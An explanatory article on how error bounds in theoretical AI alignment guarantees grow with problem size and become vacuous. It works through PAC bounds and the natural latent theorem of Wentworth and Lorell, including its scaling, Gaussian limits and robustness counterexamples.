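# How error bounds in theoretical alignment guarantees scale, and when they become vacuous

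## What does an approximate guarantee promise, and when does its bound say nothing?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including when nobody can check every action. Much of the field runs experiments on existing models, while a smaller part proves theorems. A researcher states assumptions about an AI system and its training, then derives that the system's concepts, values or answers must be right. Such theorems exist for AIs that learn values from human feedback, imitate people, or debate each other in front of a judge, and for several other arrangements.

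The assumptions never hold exactly. Human raters make mistakes, data runs out, and two models of the same world agree only roughly. A usable theorem therefore has to tolerate some error, and it usually takes this form:

If the assumptions hold to within ε, then the conclusion holds to within f(ε, size).

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number, such as 0.001, and f is the error bound, a proved limit on how wrong the conclusion can be. "Size" stands for whatever makes the problem big: the number n of variables that a concept has to explain, the number T of steps an AI takes, the depth d of a debate, or the number N of agents or M of goals. Increasing the number m of training samples, by contrast, normally shrinks the error. Many theorems add a second small number, δ (delta), the allowed probability that the guarantee fails altogether.

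The usefulness of such a theorem depends mostly on f, which is easy to overlook. If f equals ε at every size, the bound is as good for a million variables as for ten. If f equals ε times the square of the size, the theorem can be correct and still useless for anything larger than a toy problem.

Bounds also come in different units. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) measure error in bits when they prove that one agent's concepts determine another's. In their coin-flipping example, an error of 0.058 bits in the assumptions becomes about 0.12 bits in the conclusion. Whether that error is large depends on what a bit measures.

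### The units of error

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For outcomes with probabilities p it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable after someone learns another, so it is zero when the second variable determines the first. The 0.12 bits above are the conditional entropy of a yes/no variable that starts with 1 bit of entropy. The remaining uncertainty is fairly small, about the same as for a coin that lands heads 98.4% of the time.

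Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares a true probability distribution P with a model Q. It equals Σ P log₂(P/Q), the expected number of extra bits needed to describe data from P with a code built for Q. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a 90% probability, the divergence is 0.74 bits per flip. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The order matters because the average is weighted by P, so a small KL divergence limits the model's mistakes only where P puts probability. The divergence is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur, such as tails on a fair coin.

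Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their average. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. For the fair coin and the two-headed coin, it is 0.31 bits.

Regret measures error in behaviour. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is the best available policy's expected true reward minus its own. If the best policy earns 10 on average and the learned one earns 9.2, the learned policy's regret is 0.8.

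The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, if five measurements each go wrong with probability at most 1%, all five will be right with probability at least 95%. The rule does not require the failures to be independent, which is why so many of these proofs use it.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") combines ε and δ: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned result is within ε of the best. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the standard version in a few steps. Take one fixed predictor whose loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and test it on m independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result about averages, limits the probability that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than s to e^(−2ms²).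 That is not enough for a learner, because a learner picks whichever predictor did best on the same data, and the winner may just have been lucky. So the proof asks for more, namely that none of the h candidates looks much better than it is. By the union bound this fails with probability at most h·e^(−2ms²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives

s = √( ln(h/δ) / 2m ).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, s is 0.024. If a predictor errs on 9.6% of the examples, the bound guarantees with probability 99% that its true error is at most 12%. The logarithm of h appears in s because the learner searched among h candidates. Alquier explains that the name goes back to a special case studied by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in which some candidate makes no errors, so the learner's error is probably approximately equal to the correct value, zero.

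Two features of this guarantee matter more for alignment than for ordinary statistics. First, δ is the probability of drawing unlucky training data, and if that happens, the theorem guarantees nothing about the resulting system. Second, ε bounds the error rate averaged over situations like those in the data. A bound of one in a thousand doesn't restrict which cases the errors fall in, so a capable AI with bad aims could err where it would do the most damage.

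### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it is no tighter than a limit that already holds without the theorem. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a proof that a neural network misclassifies new images with probability less than 500%.

An error bound of 100% or more holds for every network, including one that is always wrong. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) describes a bound of 2 on a classifier's error as "useless but valid", and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also uses 100% error as the threshold for a vacuous bound.

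The trivial value is 1 for a probability, 1 bit for Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the gap between the best and worst possible policies for regret. For the uncertainty that remains about one variable after learning another, it is the first variable's full entropy, because learning the second cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the first.

KL divergence has no upper limit in general, so judging whether a bound on it is vacuous requires converting it into a bound on another quantity. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), with KL in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). At a KL divergence of 4 nats, this gives 1.41, which is vacuous because total variation can't exceed 1. For the same two distributions, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives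 0.99, which is barely informative but not vacuous.

The PAC formula becomes vacuous when ln(h/δ) reaches 2m. Suppose describing the learned system requires a million bits, so there are 2^1,000,000 candidates. With δ = 0.01, the formula needs about 347,000 examples to bring s below 1 and about 3.5 billion to bring it down to 0.01. Large neural networks take far more than a million bits to describe, and classical bounds of this sort are vacuous for them. *Benefits of Additive Noise* compares vacuous bounds by estimating how many samples each would need to stop being vacuous.

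The table shows four ways a bound can grow, for ε = 0.001 and a quantity that cannot exceed 1, such as a probability.

| Growth of the bound | Size 10 | Size 1,000 | Size 1,000,000 | Vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | never |
| Linear: size × ε | 0.01 | 1 (vacuous) | 1,000 (vacuous) | size 1,000 |
| Quadratic: size² × ε | 0.1 | 1,000 (vacuous) | 1,000,000,000 (vacuous) | size 32 |
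| Compounding: 1 − (1 − ε)^size | 0.00996 | 0.632 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | never, but above 0.99 from size 4,603 |

The linear row is the union bound. The compounding row is the exact probability of at least one failure when the failures are independent. It never reaches 1, so it is never vacuous by the strict definition, but at size one million it is too close to 1 to be reassuring. A higher ceiling helps only to a limited extent. For a variable with 20 bits of entropy, the linear bound becomes vacuous at size 20,000 and the quadratic bound at 142.

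The table also shows how accurate the assumptions must be to achieve a given final error. For a final error of 0.01 at size 1,000,000, a linear bound requires ε = 10⁻⁸ and a quadratic one requires ε = 10⁻¹⁴. Checking an error rate to within 10⁻⁸ with 99% confidence takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ independent tests by Hoeffding's inequality. If no test fails, 460 million are enough, which is feasible for some software but not for human judgments.

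### Loose bounds, real errors and missing constants

A vacuous bound is not evidence that the system fails. Consider a system with 1,000 components, each of which fails with probability 0.001. The union bound on the probability of any failure is 1. The true probability is 0.001 if a shared cause makes all the components fail together, 0.632 if they fail independently, and 1 if no two ever fail at once. The bound is the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. However, a large measured value of ε, the bound's input, is a reason to worry with or without a theorem.

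Often the true error is small and the bound is large only because the proof is loose. Tracking the errors on two of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions separately lowers their bound from 0.12 bits to 0.058. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) tightens a family of bounds from the 1970s, whose proofs compare the real data with an imaginary second data set, the "ghost sample". The paper replaces a lossy step in that comparison with a nearly exact calculation and tunes the size of the ghost sample. For the same classifiers, the new bound is almost never vacuous, even with 100 examples, where the earlier bounds often were.

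Some bounds stay vacuous however carefully they are calculated, because of the method of proof. The PAC derivation above bounds the largest gap between observed and true error over all candidates, an approach known as uniform convergence. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs cases in which the learned classifier has a tiny true error but every uniform convergence bound stays close to 1. A different kind of argument might still give a useful bound for such a classifier.

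A lower bound is a proof that no method in a stated class can do better than a given error. When it grows at the same rate as the upper bound, the large error can actually occur, and no cleverer proof will remove it. In the 1,000-component system, the union bound is exact when no two components fail together, so it can't be improved without assuming something about how failures relate.

Learning theory has a well-known example. The VC dimension v of a class of yes/no classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. As Leboeuf and colleagues recount, researchers proved that no bound based only on v and the number of training examples, m, can shrink faster than √(v/m), up to a constant. With v = 1,000 and m = 100,000, that ratio is 0.1. Others then obtained "fast rates" close to v/m, or 0.01 here, by assuming more about the data, for instance that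 few cases lie near the boundary between the two labels. Such assumptions are often hard to verify, but getting past a lower bound usually seems to require them. Adding one is worthwhile only if it is easier to believe than the conclusion. A lower bound also describes only the worst case. Some system that meets the assumptions errs this badly, but the system at hand may not.

Many bounds give no number because theorists often prove only that an error is at most "some constant" times an expression, without stating the constant. Such a bound is useful for comparing rates of growth, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy a system. The constant can be enormous. For example, one upper bound for VC classes matches the rate of the √(v/m) lower bound exactly, while an older one is worse by a logarithmic factor. Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that the bound with the better rate becomes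 the tighter of the two only at around 10³³⁵ × v samples, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Recent alignment theorems have the same gap. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) concerns language models that grade their own answers and train on the grades. Its proof covers an infinite set of policies with a finite grid. A finer grid approximates the policies better but leaves more candidates to control, and the proof balances the two effects "ignoring constants", so the result is a rate. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) bounds regret by an expression that includes e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and also omits a constant. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. But without the constant, nobody can use the bound to calculate how much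 data would bring the regret below 1% of the maximum, or even below the maximum itself.

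## How does error grow with the number of variables when two agents compare concepts?

A person and an AI can make the same predictions while describing the world with different internal variables. People can give an AI instructions about a concept, or check its beliefs about that concept, only if something in the AI's model corresponds to it. The natural latent theorem gives conditions under which such a counterpart must exist, and bounds the error when the conditions hold only roughly.

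### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observable variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Each agent's model may also contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observables, and Alice's can be completely different from Bob's. To explain why two distant chunks of a gas look alike, Alice might use the temperature, while Bob might use the detailed motion of all the gas in between.

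The conditions use mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when X and Y are independent. I(X;Y|Z) is the same quantity when Z is already known.

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ. For two observables, the mediation error ε_med is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence that remains between them once Λ is known. For more than two, it is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ.

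A latent Λ′ is redundant if each observable alone determines it. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest of the conditional entropies H(Λ′|Xⱼ). For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph if every patch shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close, because it can be measured from any one chunk of the gas, and the chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

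The theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent, approximately:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If Alice's concept Λ′ is redundant and Bob's latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then someone who knows Λ has at most this many bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ are related only through Λ, so any information found in both must also be in Λ.

The proof needs only two observables. Start with the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ, and split it into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

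H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), and so at most ε_red, because extra knowledge can't raise average uncertainty. For the other term, add X₂ to Λ′, which can only increase the information, and split again:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

Here I(X₂;X₁|Λ) is the mediation error. The remaining term can't exceed H(Λ′|X₂), which is again at most ε_red. Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

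*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the same argument in diagrams, applying a "Dangly Bit Lemma" twice. By this lemma, attaching a copy of a variable Y to a variable X in a diagram adds at most H(Y|X) to the diagram's error. In both versions, the errors add with no multiplying factor.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times (X₁), then another 1,000 times (X₂). The bias is the mediator Λ, with zero error because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant latent Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often.

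The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly does, except when the bias is close to one half. An estimate from 1,000 flips is good to roughly 0.03 in either direction, so the doubtful cases make up about 6% of the possible biases, and in those the median is close to a fresh coin flip. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits. The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (The tighter bound of 0.058 comes from noticing that one of the two redundancy errors is zero.)

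This bound of 0.12 bits on the average entropy is well below the median's 1 bit, and it also limits the chance of error. If the best guess about a yes/no variable is wrong with probability p, the variable's entropy h(p) is at least 2p, because h is concave and equals 2p at p = 0 and p = ½. So someone who knows the bias misidentifies the median at most about 6% of the time. The actual values for this coin are about 0.041 bits and 1.3%.

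### Where the factor of n comes from

The same paper treats 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as 1,000 separate observables. Wentworth and Lorell call their error bound in that example "quite poor" because it scales with n. At first this seems to conflict with the proof above, which contains no n because one can pick any two observables and ignore the rest.

The explanation is that the definition changed. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell called a latent redundant if dropping any one observable loses almost no information about it. The September version requires each observable on its own to determine the latent, but it keeps the draft's die example, in which any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000.

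For a die, the draft's condition is much easier to satisfy, because a single roll gives little information about the bias, while 999 rolls give almost as much as 1,000. But the proof then has to use the condition once per observable. Suppose that all n observables together determine Λ′, and that any n − 1 of them leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about it. If someone who knows an exact mediator Λ learns the observables one at a time, no uncertainty about Λ′ remains at the end. Because the observables are independent given Λ, Xⱼ removes no more uncertainty when it comes early than when it comes last, and when it comes last it removes at most ε bits. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is therefore at most nε bits.

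A version of the coin example shows how the definitions compare. Suppose the coin is flipped 1,000 times and Λ′ records whether at least 500 flips landed heads, which is about 1 bit of information. Any 999 flips determine Λ′ unless exactly 499 of them are heads. This happens about 2.5% of the time and leaves a full bit of uncertainty, so ε is about 0.025 bits.

| What must reveal Λ′ | Redundancy error | Bound on H(Λ′\|Λ) |
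|---|---|---|
| Each single flip | 0.81 bits | 1.62 bits (vacuous) |
| Any 999 of the 1,000 flips | 0.001 bits | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 bit (vacuous) |
| Each block of 500 flips | 0.041 bits | 0.082 bits |

More flips wouldn't rescue the middle row. With n flips ε is about 1/n, so nε stays at 1 bit.

A cleverer proof could not remove the factor of n in general, because a quantity can depend very little on each variable and still be entirely missing from a perfect mediator. Suppose 1,000 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1, and Λ′ is their total plus random noise with variance 1,000. Because the numbers are already independent, even a constant counts as a perfect mediator. Each number adds only 0.00072 bits of information about Λ′ once the other 999 are known. All 1,000 together give 0.5 bits and the constant gives none, so the true error is 0.5 bits. The bound is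 1,000 × 0.00072 = 0.72 bits.

### Grouping, and what it costs

The last row of the table shows Wentworth and Lorell's remedy, which is to treat the first 500 rolls and the second 500 as two observables and apply the two-variable theorem. This removes the factor of n and lowers the bound for the coin to 0.082 bits, or at most a 4% chance of misidentifying Λ′. They had already pointed out in the post that first set out the n-variable theorem that the two-variable bound applies to a concept readable from either half of a system.

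Grouping also weakens the requirement on Bob's latent, which only has to account for dependence between the two blocks, not within each one.

The drawback of grouping variables into blocks is that each block has to carry the concept on its own. An estimate of a die's bias from 500 rolls has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as one from 1,000, so the concept has to be a little coarser. Grouping can also lose a concept entirely. If a bicycle appears only in the left half of a photograph, its colour is redundant across many small patches but not across the left and right halves. A different grouping might work for the bicycle but fail for something else in the picture, and the two agents have to use the same grouping. Grouping also can't make up for too little data. Two single flips of a coin have no good natural latent, because neither flip comes close to revealing the bias.

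The effect of grouping depends on how precise the concept is. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* tests a system of 24 noisy measurements of one hidden number, where the noise has half the standard deviation of the number. A single measurement lacks 2.139 bits of the information the whole set gives about the number, while any 23 measurements lack 0.030 bits.

Choosing another concept would not make the single-measurement (redundancy) condition hold here. The post proves that resampling every measurement from its distribution given the others produces a latent whose redundancy error is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, where ε_med and ε_red are the mediation and redundancy errors of any natural latent in the system. The resampled latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, so any latent that mediates perfectly (ε_med = 0) must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits.

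Two groups of 12 measurements do much better than single measurements, but each group still has an error of about 0.49 bits, so the two errors total 0.99. The 24 leave-one-out errors add up to only 0.73, so grouping does not improve on the factor of n for a concept this precise. More measurements wouldn't help much either, because each group's error would rise towards half a bit.

### Why two views can't share everything

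That half bit is a general limit for quantities of this kind. The proofs above take the errors in the conditions as given and derive what follows from them. A result from July 2026 concerns how small those errors can be, and it builds on two older ideas in information theory about what two variables have in common.

Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed exactly from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. It is very sensitive to noise. If X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a perfect copy of it, their Gács–Körner information is 1 bit. If X₂ is instead replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information drops to zero. Every combination of values is now possible, so no non-constant function of X₁ is certain to equal a function of X₂.

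Wyner common information is the smallest possible I(X₁,X₂;Λ) over all exact mediators Λ, which is the size of the simplest complete explanation of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. It is never less than the mutual information and usually exceeds it. For example, if X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of X₁ that is flipped 10% of the time, their mutual information is 0.531 bits and their Wyner common information is 0.873 bits.

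An exact natural latent must be computable from each view and also explain everything, so it exists only when all three quantities are equal. Even a little noise makes them unequal, leaving only approximate natural latents.

To see how good the approximation can be, we can measure the redundancy error as the information about the concept that one view lacks and the other would supply. Let E₁ = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) be this error for X₁, and let E₂ be the same with the views swapped. Wentworth and Lorell worked with latents defined by this looser measure before switching to ones that each view nearly determines. The looser measure suits continuous quantities, which finite data cannot determine exactly. It never exceeds the conditional entropy used in the theorem, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on that entropy.

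The sum rule for these errors takes two steps. Split the information that both views give about Λ, taking X₂ first:

I(X₁,X₂;Λ) = I(X₂;Λ) + E₂.

Then split the information that X₁ and Λ together give about X₂, in both orders:

I(X₁;X₂) + E₁ = I(X₂;Λ) + ε_med.

Solve for E₂ and E₁ and add them. The I(X₂;Λ) terms cancel, leaving

E₁ + E₂ = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + ε_med.

This identity holds for any distribution. When the mediation is exact, the smallest possible total is the Wyner information minus the mutual information.

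That gap has no known formula for most distributions, but it has one for Gaussian (bell-curve) views. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) computes the Wyner information of two Gaussian variables, and *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) proves the formula in a different way. If the views have correlation r, their Wyner information is ½·log₂((1+r)/(1−r)) and their mutual information is −½·log₂(1−r²), so the gap is log₂(1+r). The bits missed by the two views therefore total at least log₂(1+r), and at least one view misses ½·log₂(1+r) or more. With a symmetric latent, each view misses exactly ½·log₂(1+r).

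| Correlation r | Information shared by the views | Simplest complete explanation | Missed by each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 2.12 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 3.82 bits | 0.496 bits |
| 0.999999 | 9.47 bits | 10.47 bits | 0.500 bits |

The missing part grows toward half a bit as the views become more alike. Each view is the latent plus a little private noise, so someone who has both views can average them and halve the variance of their estimate. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information, however small the variance already was. When r is exactly 1, the missing part is zero, because the two views are identical and the view itself can be the shared concept.

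The same thing happens with dice. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same die, with both runs the same length, and the concept is the exact probability of a six. That probability explains everything the runs have in common, so the mediation error is zero. But adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, so her run alone gives about half a bit less information about the probability than both runs together. The gap stays about half a bit even with a million rolls each. If the concept is the die's full bias, which takes five numbers to specify, the gap is about 2.5 bits.

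### Trading one error for the other

A concept that leaves some of the dependence unexplained can be easier to read off each view. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) describes the relevant quantity, a relaxed Wyner information that allows the mediator a fixed amount of error. For Gaussian views the 2019 proof covers this version too. If s is the correlation that remains between the views given Λ, the mediation error is at least −½·log₂(1−s²), and the smallest achievable redundancy error in each view is

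½·log₂((1+r)/(1+s)).

This equals the floor for exact mediation at s = 0 and is zero at s = r, where the "concept" is a constant that explains nothing.

The first small amount of tolerance has the largest effect. With r = 0.9, leaving 0.1 of the 1.20 shared bits unexplained cuts the information missing from each view from 0.46 bits to 0.24. The lowest achievable value for the larger of the two errors is 0.18 bits at this correlation, and it rises to 0.21 as r approaches 1. So when the views are Gaussian and nearly identical, no shared concept can have both errors below about a fifth of a bit, and a theorem that assumes a smaller ε for such views is vacuous.

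It is unclear how far this extends beyond Gaussians. The general lower bound on the relaxed Wyner information is the mutual information minus the allowed error, and substituting it into the sum rule shows only that the missing information can't be negative. *Common Information Components Analysis* notes that the exact trade-off is unknown even for a fair bit and its noisy copy. *Introduction*, the first post in the series on Gaussian natural latents, acknowledges that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian.

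### When half a bit matters

Half a bit would be a serious loss for a yes/no concept worth 1 bit, because someone left with that much uncertainty guesses wrong between 11% and 25% of the time. But yes/no concepts can lose much less. For a fair bit and a copy flipped 1% of the time, the sum rule gives a floor of 0.035 bits per view at exact mediation, and this floor approaches zero as flips become rarer. The coin's median also loses little, at 0.058 bits, but it avoids the floor for a different reason: it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits that the two batches share.

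The half-bit error applies to continuous quantities at full precision, where it affects the last digits. If two thermometers each measure a temperature to within 0.0014 degrees, pooling their readings narrows this to 0.001, a difference that matters very little. *$500 Bounty Problem* gives a similar example with the coin. The first binary digit of the bias is easy to read from either batch and the later digits are largely noise, so keeping only the early digits loses little. Weak overlap between the views is more worrying. At a correlation of 0.5, a concept that explains all the dependence between the views leaves each one missing 0.29 bits, more than the 0.21 bits they share.

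Losing half a bit from a 1,000-bit concept would be a negligible 0.05% error. However, a concept that large would normally combine many quantities, and for independent Gaussian quantities the losses add. If the two agents' views were nearly identical, a hundred such quantities at ten bits each would lose about 50 bits per view, or 5%. The error then grows linearly with the number of quantities in the concept, and no grouping of the observables removes it. An agent can reduce the error by sharing less. *Introduction* reports that, for a given limit on error, the best shared concept drops the weakly correlated quantities and keeps only the strong ones, each with the same leftover correlation.

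## How fragile are the guarantees about shared concepts?

The natural latent theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but a person and an AI that learned from different data will agree only roughly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that a small difference in predictions can cause a large difference in concepts.

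### The million-bit channel

A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out another million bits, X₂. Under the "copy" theory, the output always equals the input, while under the "scramble" theory, the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice is almost certain of the copy theory and gives the scramble theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

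If the output matches the input, Alice gave this particular pair of strings a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Bob expected a match only if the copy theory was true, so he gave it a probability 2⁵⁰ times smaller. If the strings don't match, Alice's probability was 2⁵⁰ times smaller than Bob's. The KL divergence between the two agents is therefore about 50 bits in either direction.

Alice's natural latent is the transmitted string. It mediates perfectly, and X₁ determines it exactly. X₂ also determines it unless the channel scrambles, in which case a million bits are missing, so the average error is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. In Bob's model, the two strings share almost no information, so his natural latent is empty. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the information the strings share, again about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Both latents are natural to within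 a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits of information about the channel and Bob's contains none.

A bound linear in the divergence would need a constant of at least 20,000 to cover this case, and other channels need larger ones. For a channel with N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵇ for the other theory, the divergence is about b, each latent's error is about N × 2⁻ᵇ, and the latents differ by N bits. If b = 100 and N = 2⁵⁰, the errors are about 10⁻¹⁵ bits and the constant would have to exceed 10¹³. No constant works for every b, even if the bound uses a fixed power of the divergence instead. An exponential bound, such as the latents' error times 2 to the power of the divergence, is consistent with these channels. But for the million-bit channel that bound comes to a million bits, which is the whole concept, so it is vacuous.

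### Could another bound replace it?

Wentworth suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here. Fifty bits is little compared with two million bits of data, but is enough evidence to raise a theory's odds from one in 10¹⁵ to even. The total variation distance between Alice and Bob is 1 − 2⁻⁴⁹ and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost 1 bit, both close to the maximum of 1. The counterexample therefore doesn't affect a theorem that requires either measure to be small.

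However, a theorem based on Jensen–Shannon divergence would need an error bound that grows in proportion to the size of the concept. Suppose Alice thinks the channel always scrambles, while Bob thinks it copies 1% of the time. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.005 bits. Alice needs no latent, but Bob's has to contain the string whenever the channel copies it. Bob's latent is natural to within 0.08 bits and contains about 10,000 bits on average. An error of that size might be tolerable, since 10,000 bits is 1% of the string. But Wentworth is reluctant to give up KL divergence, because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics.

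Another option is to choose the latent more carefully, using the resampling construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. It redraws every variable from its distribution given the others and uses the new values, X′, as the latent. Redrawing is meant to keep the information the variables share and discard the noise private to each one. For Alice, X′ nearly always contains the transmitted string. For Bob, it is nearly always fresh noise, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of including the true input and the same chance of including the true output. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But if both agents learned the same value of X′, their conclusions about the channel would differ by only about 100 bits.

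A month later, an addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* extended this to any pair of distributions P and Q over n variables. Given the same data X, the agents' distributions for X′ satisfy

D(P[X′|X] ‖ Q[X′|X]) ≤ n × D(P‖Q),

where D is KL divergence and the left side is an average over X under P. The proof uses the chain rule, which splits D(P‖Q) into a divergence about all the variables except Xᵢ and a divergence about Xᵢ given the rest. Neither part can be negative, so the second is at most D(P‖Q), and there are n such terms to add. For the channel the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, which is exact. For a thousand variables and the same divergence it is 50,000 bits.

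The post calls the factor of n "mediocre" and predicts that a better proof will reduce it. Reducing it would require an extra assumption. Suppose Alice is certain that n coin flips will contain an even number of heads, while Bob thinks the flips are fair and independent. The divergence between their distributions is 1 bit. But given any n − 1 of the flips, Alice knows the remaining one, while Bob still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so each flip contributes 1 bit and the total is n bits. Alice's distribution has no good natural latent, so a proof that assumed one might still reduce the factor.

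*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* covers another possible requirement, that a latent remain natural under several distributions at once. If such a latent has redundancy error ε over a mixture, its error under a component with weight w is at most ε/w, because that component contributes at least w times its own error to the total. This bound is useful when the weights are 10% or 50%. With a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and a mixture error of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, the bound is again about a million bits.

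### Should concepts survive a small update?

Several readers of the tiny mixtures post doubted that this kind of stability is desirable. One commenter imagined two competing theories of brain activity and a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between them. The paper contains few bits compared with a brain, yet researchers who read it would be right to reorganise their concepts. The commenter also pointed out that people with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts and a probability for each.

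This seems like a good description of the channel. Alice and Bob both understand "the string that gets through if the channel copies" and disagree only about whether it applies. Translating between them theory by theory would work, but that isn't how the theorem works.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument for shared concepts. It adds that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment, because they make different predictions. In the channel example, if the first hundred output bits match the input, Bob's odds on the copy theory rise from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, while a single mismatch would lead Alice to accept Bob's theory. The loophole is more serious when the theories differ only about situations that nobody can test in advance.

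### Concepts that contain noise

Even when two agents agree perfectly, the theorem applies only if each view nearly determines Alice's concept, so that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are small. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent of this kind deterministic. The condition for a stochastic natural latent is looser, requiring only that each view add little information about Λ once the other is known.

Noise affects the stochastic errors and the conditional entropies differently. If Alice attaches a thousand private coin flips to her concept, its stochastic errors don't change, because neither view contains any information about the flips, but the conditional entropies rise by a thousand bits. Bob can't know the flips, so a theorem that his latent determines hers can't cover concepts like this one.

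If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the possible pairs of values (x₁, x₂) fall into separate blocks. Each value of X₁ or X₂ belongs to only one block, and the two variables are independent within a block, so the block's label is an exact deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds for approximate latents. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof that whenever a stochastic latent with error ε exists, so does a deterministic latent with an error of roughly ε (2ε or 3ε would do). The bound also had to hold for large ε.

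### The August 2025 proof

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had solved the problem themselves. Because of the proof, they rewrote their paper on natural latents to focus on the deterministic kind.

The proof replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone, and then merges values of the latent until the result is a function of X₂. After the first step, X₁ gives no information about Λ′ beyond what X₂ gives. The difficulty is to show that the error in the other direction, the information X₂ gives about Λ′ beyond what X₁ gives, is small. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that this error is at most 9ε.

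The factor of 9 arises because the proof has three steps and the error bound grows with the square of the number of steps. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so errors measured with it can't simply be added. But for two very similar distributions, it is close to 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared Euclidean distance between √P and √Q. Each step in the proof covers a distance of at most √(ε/2), so the total is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

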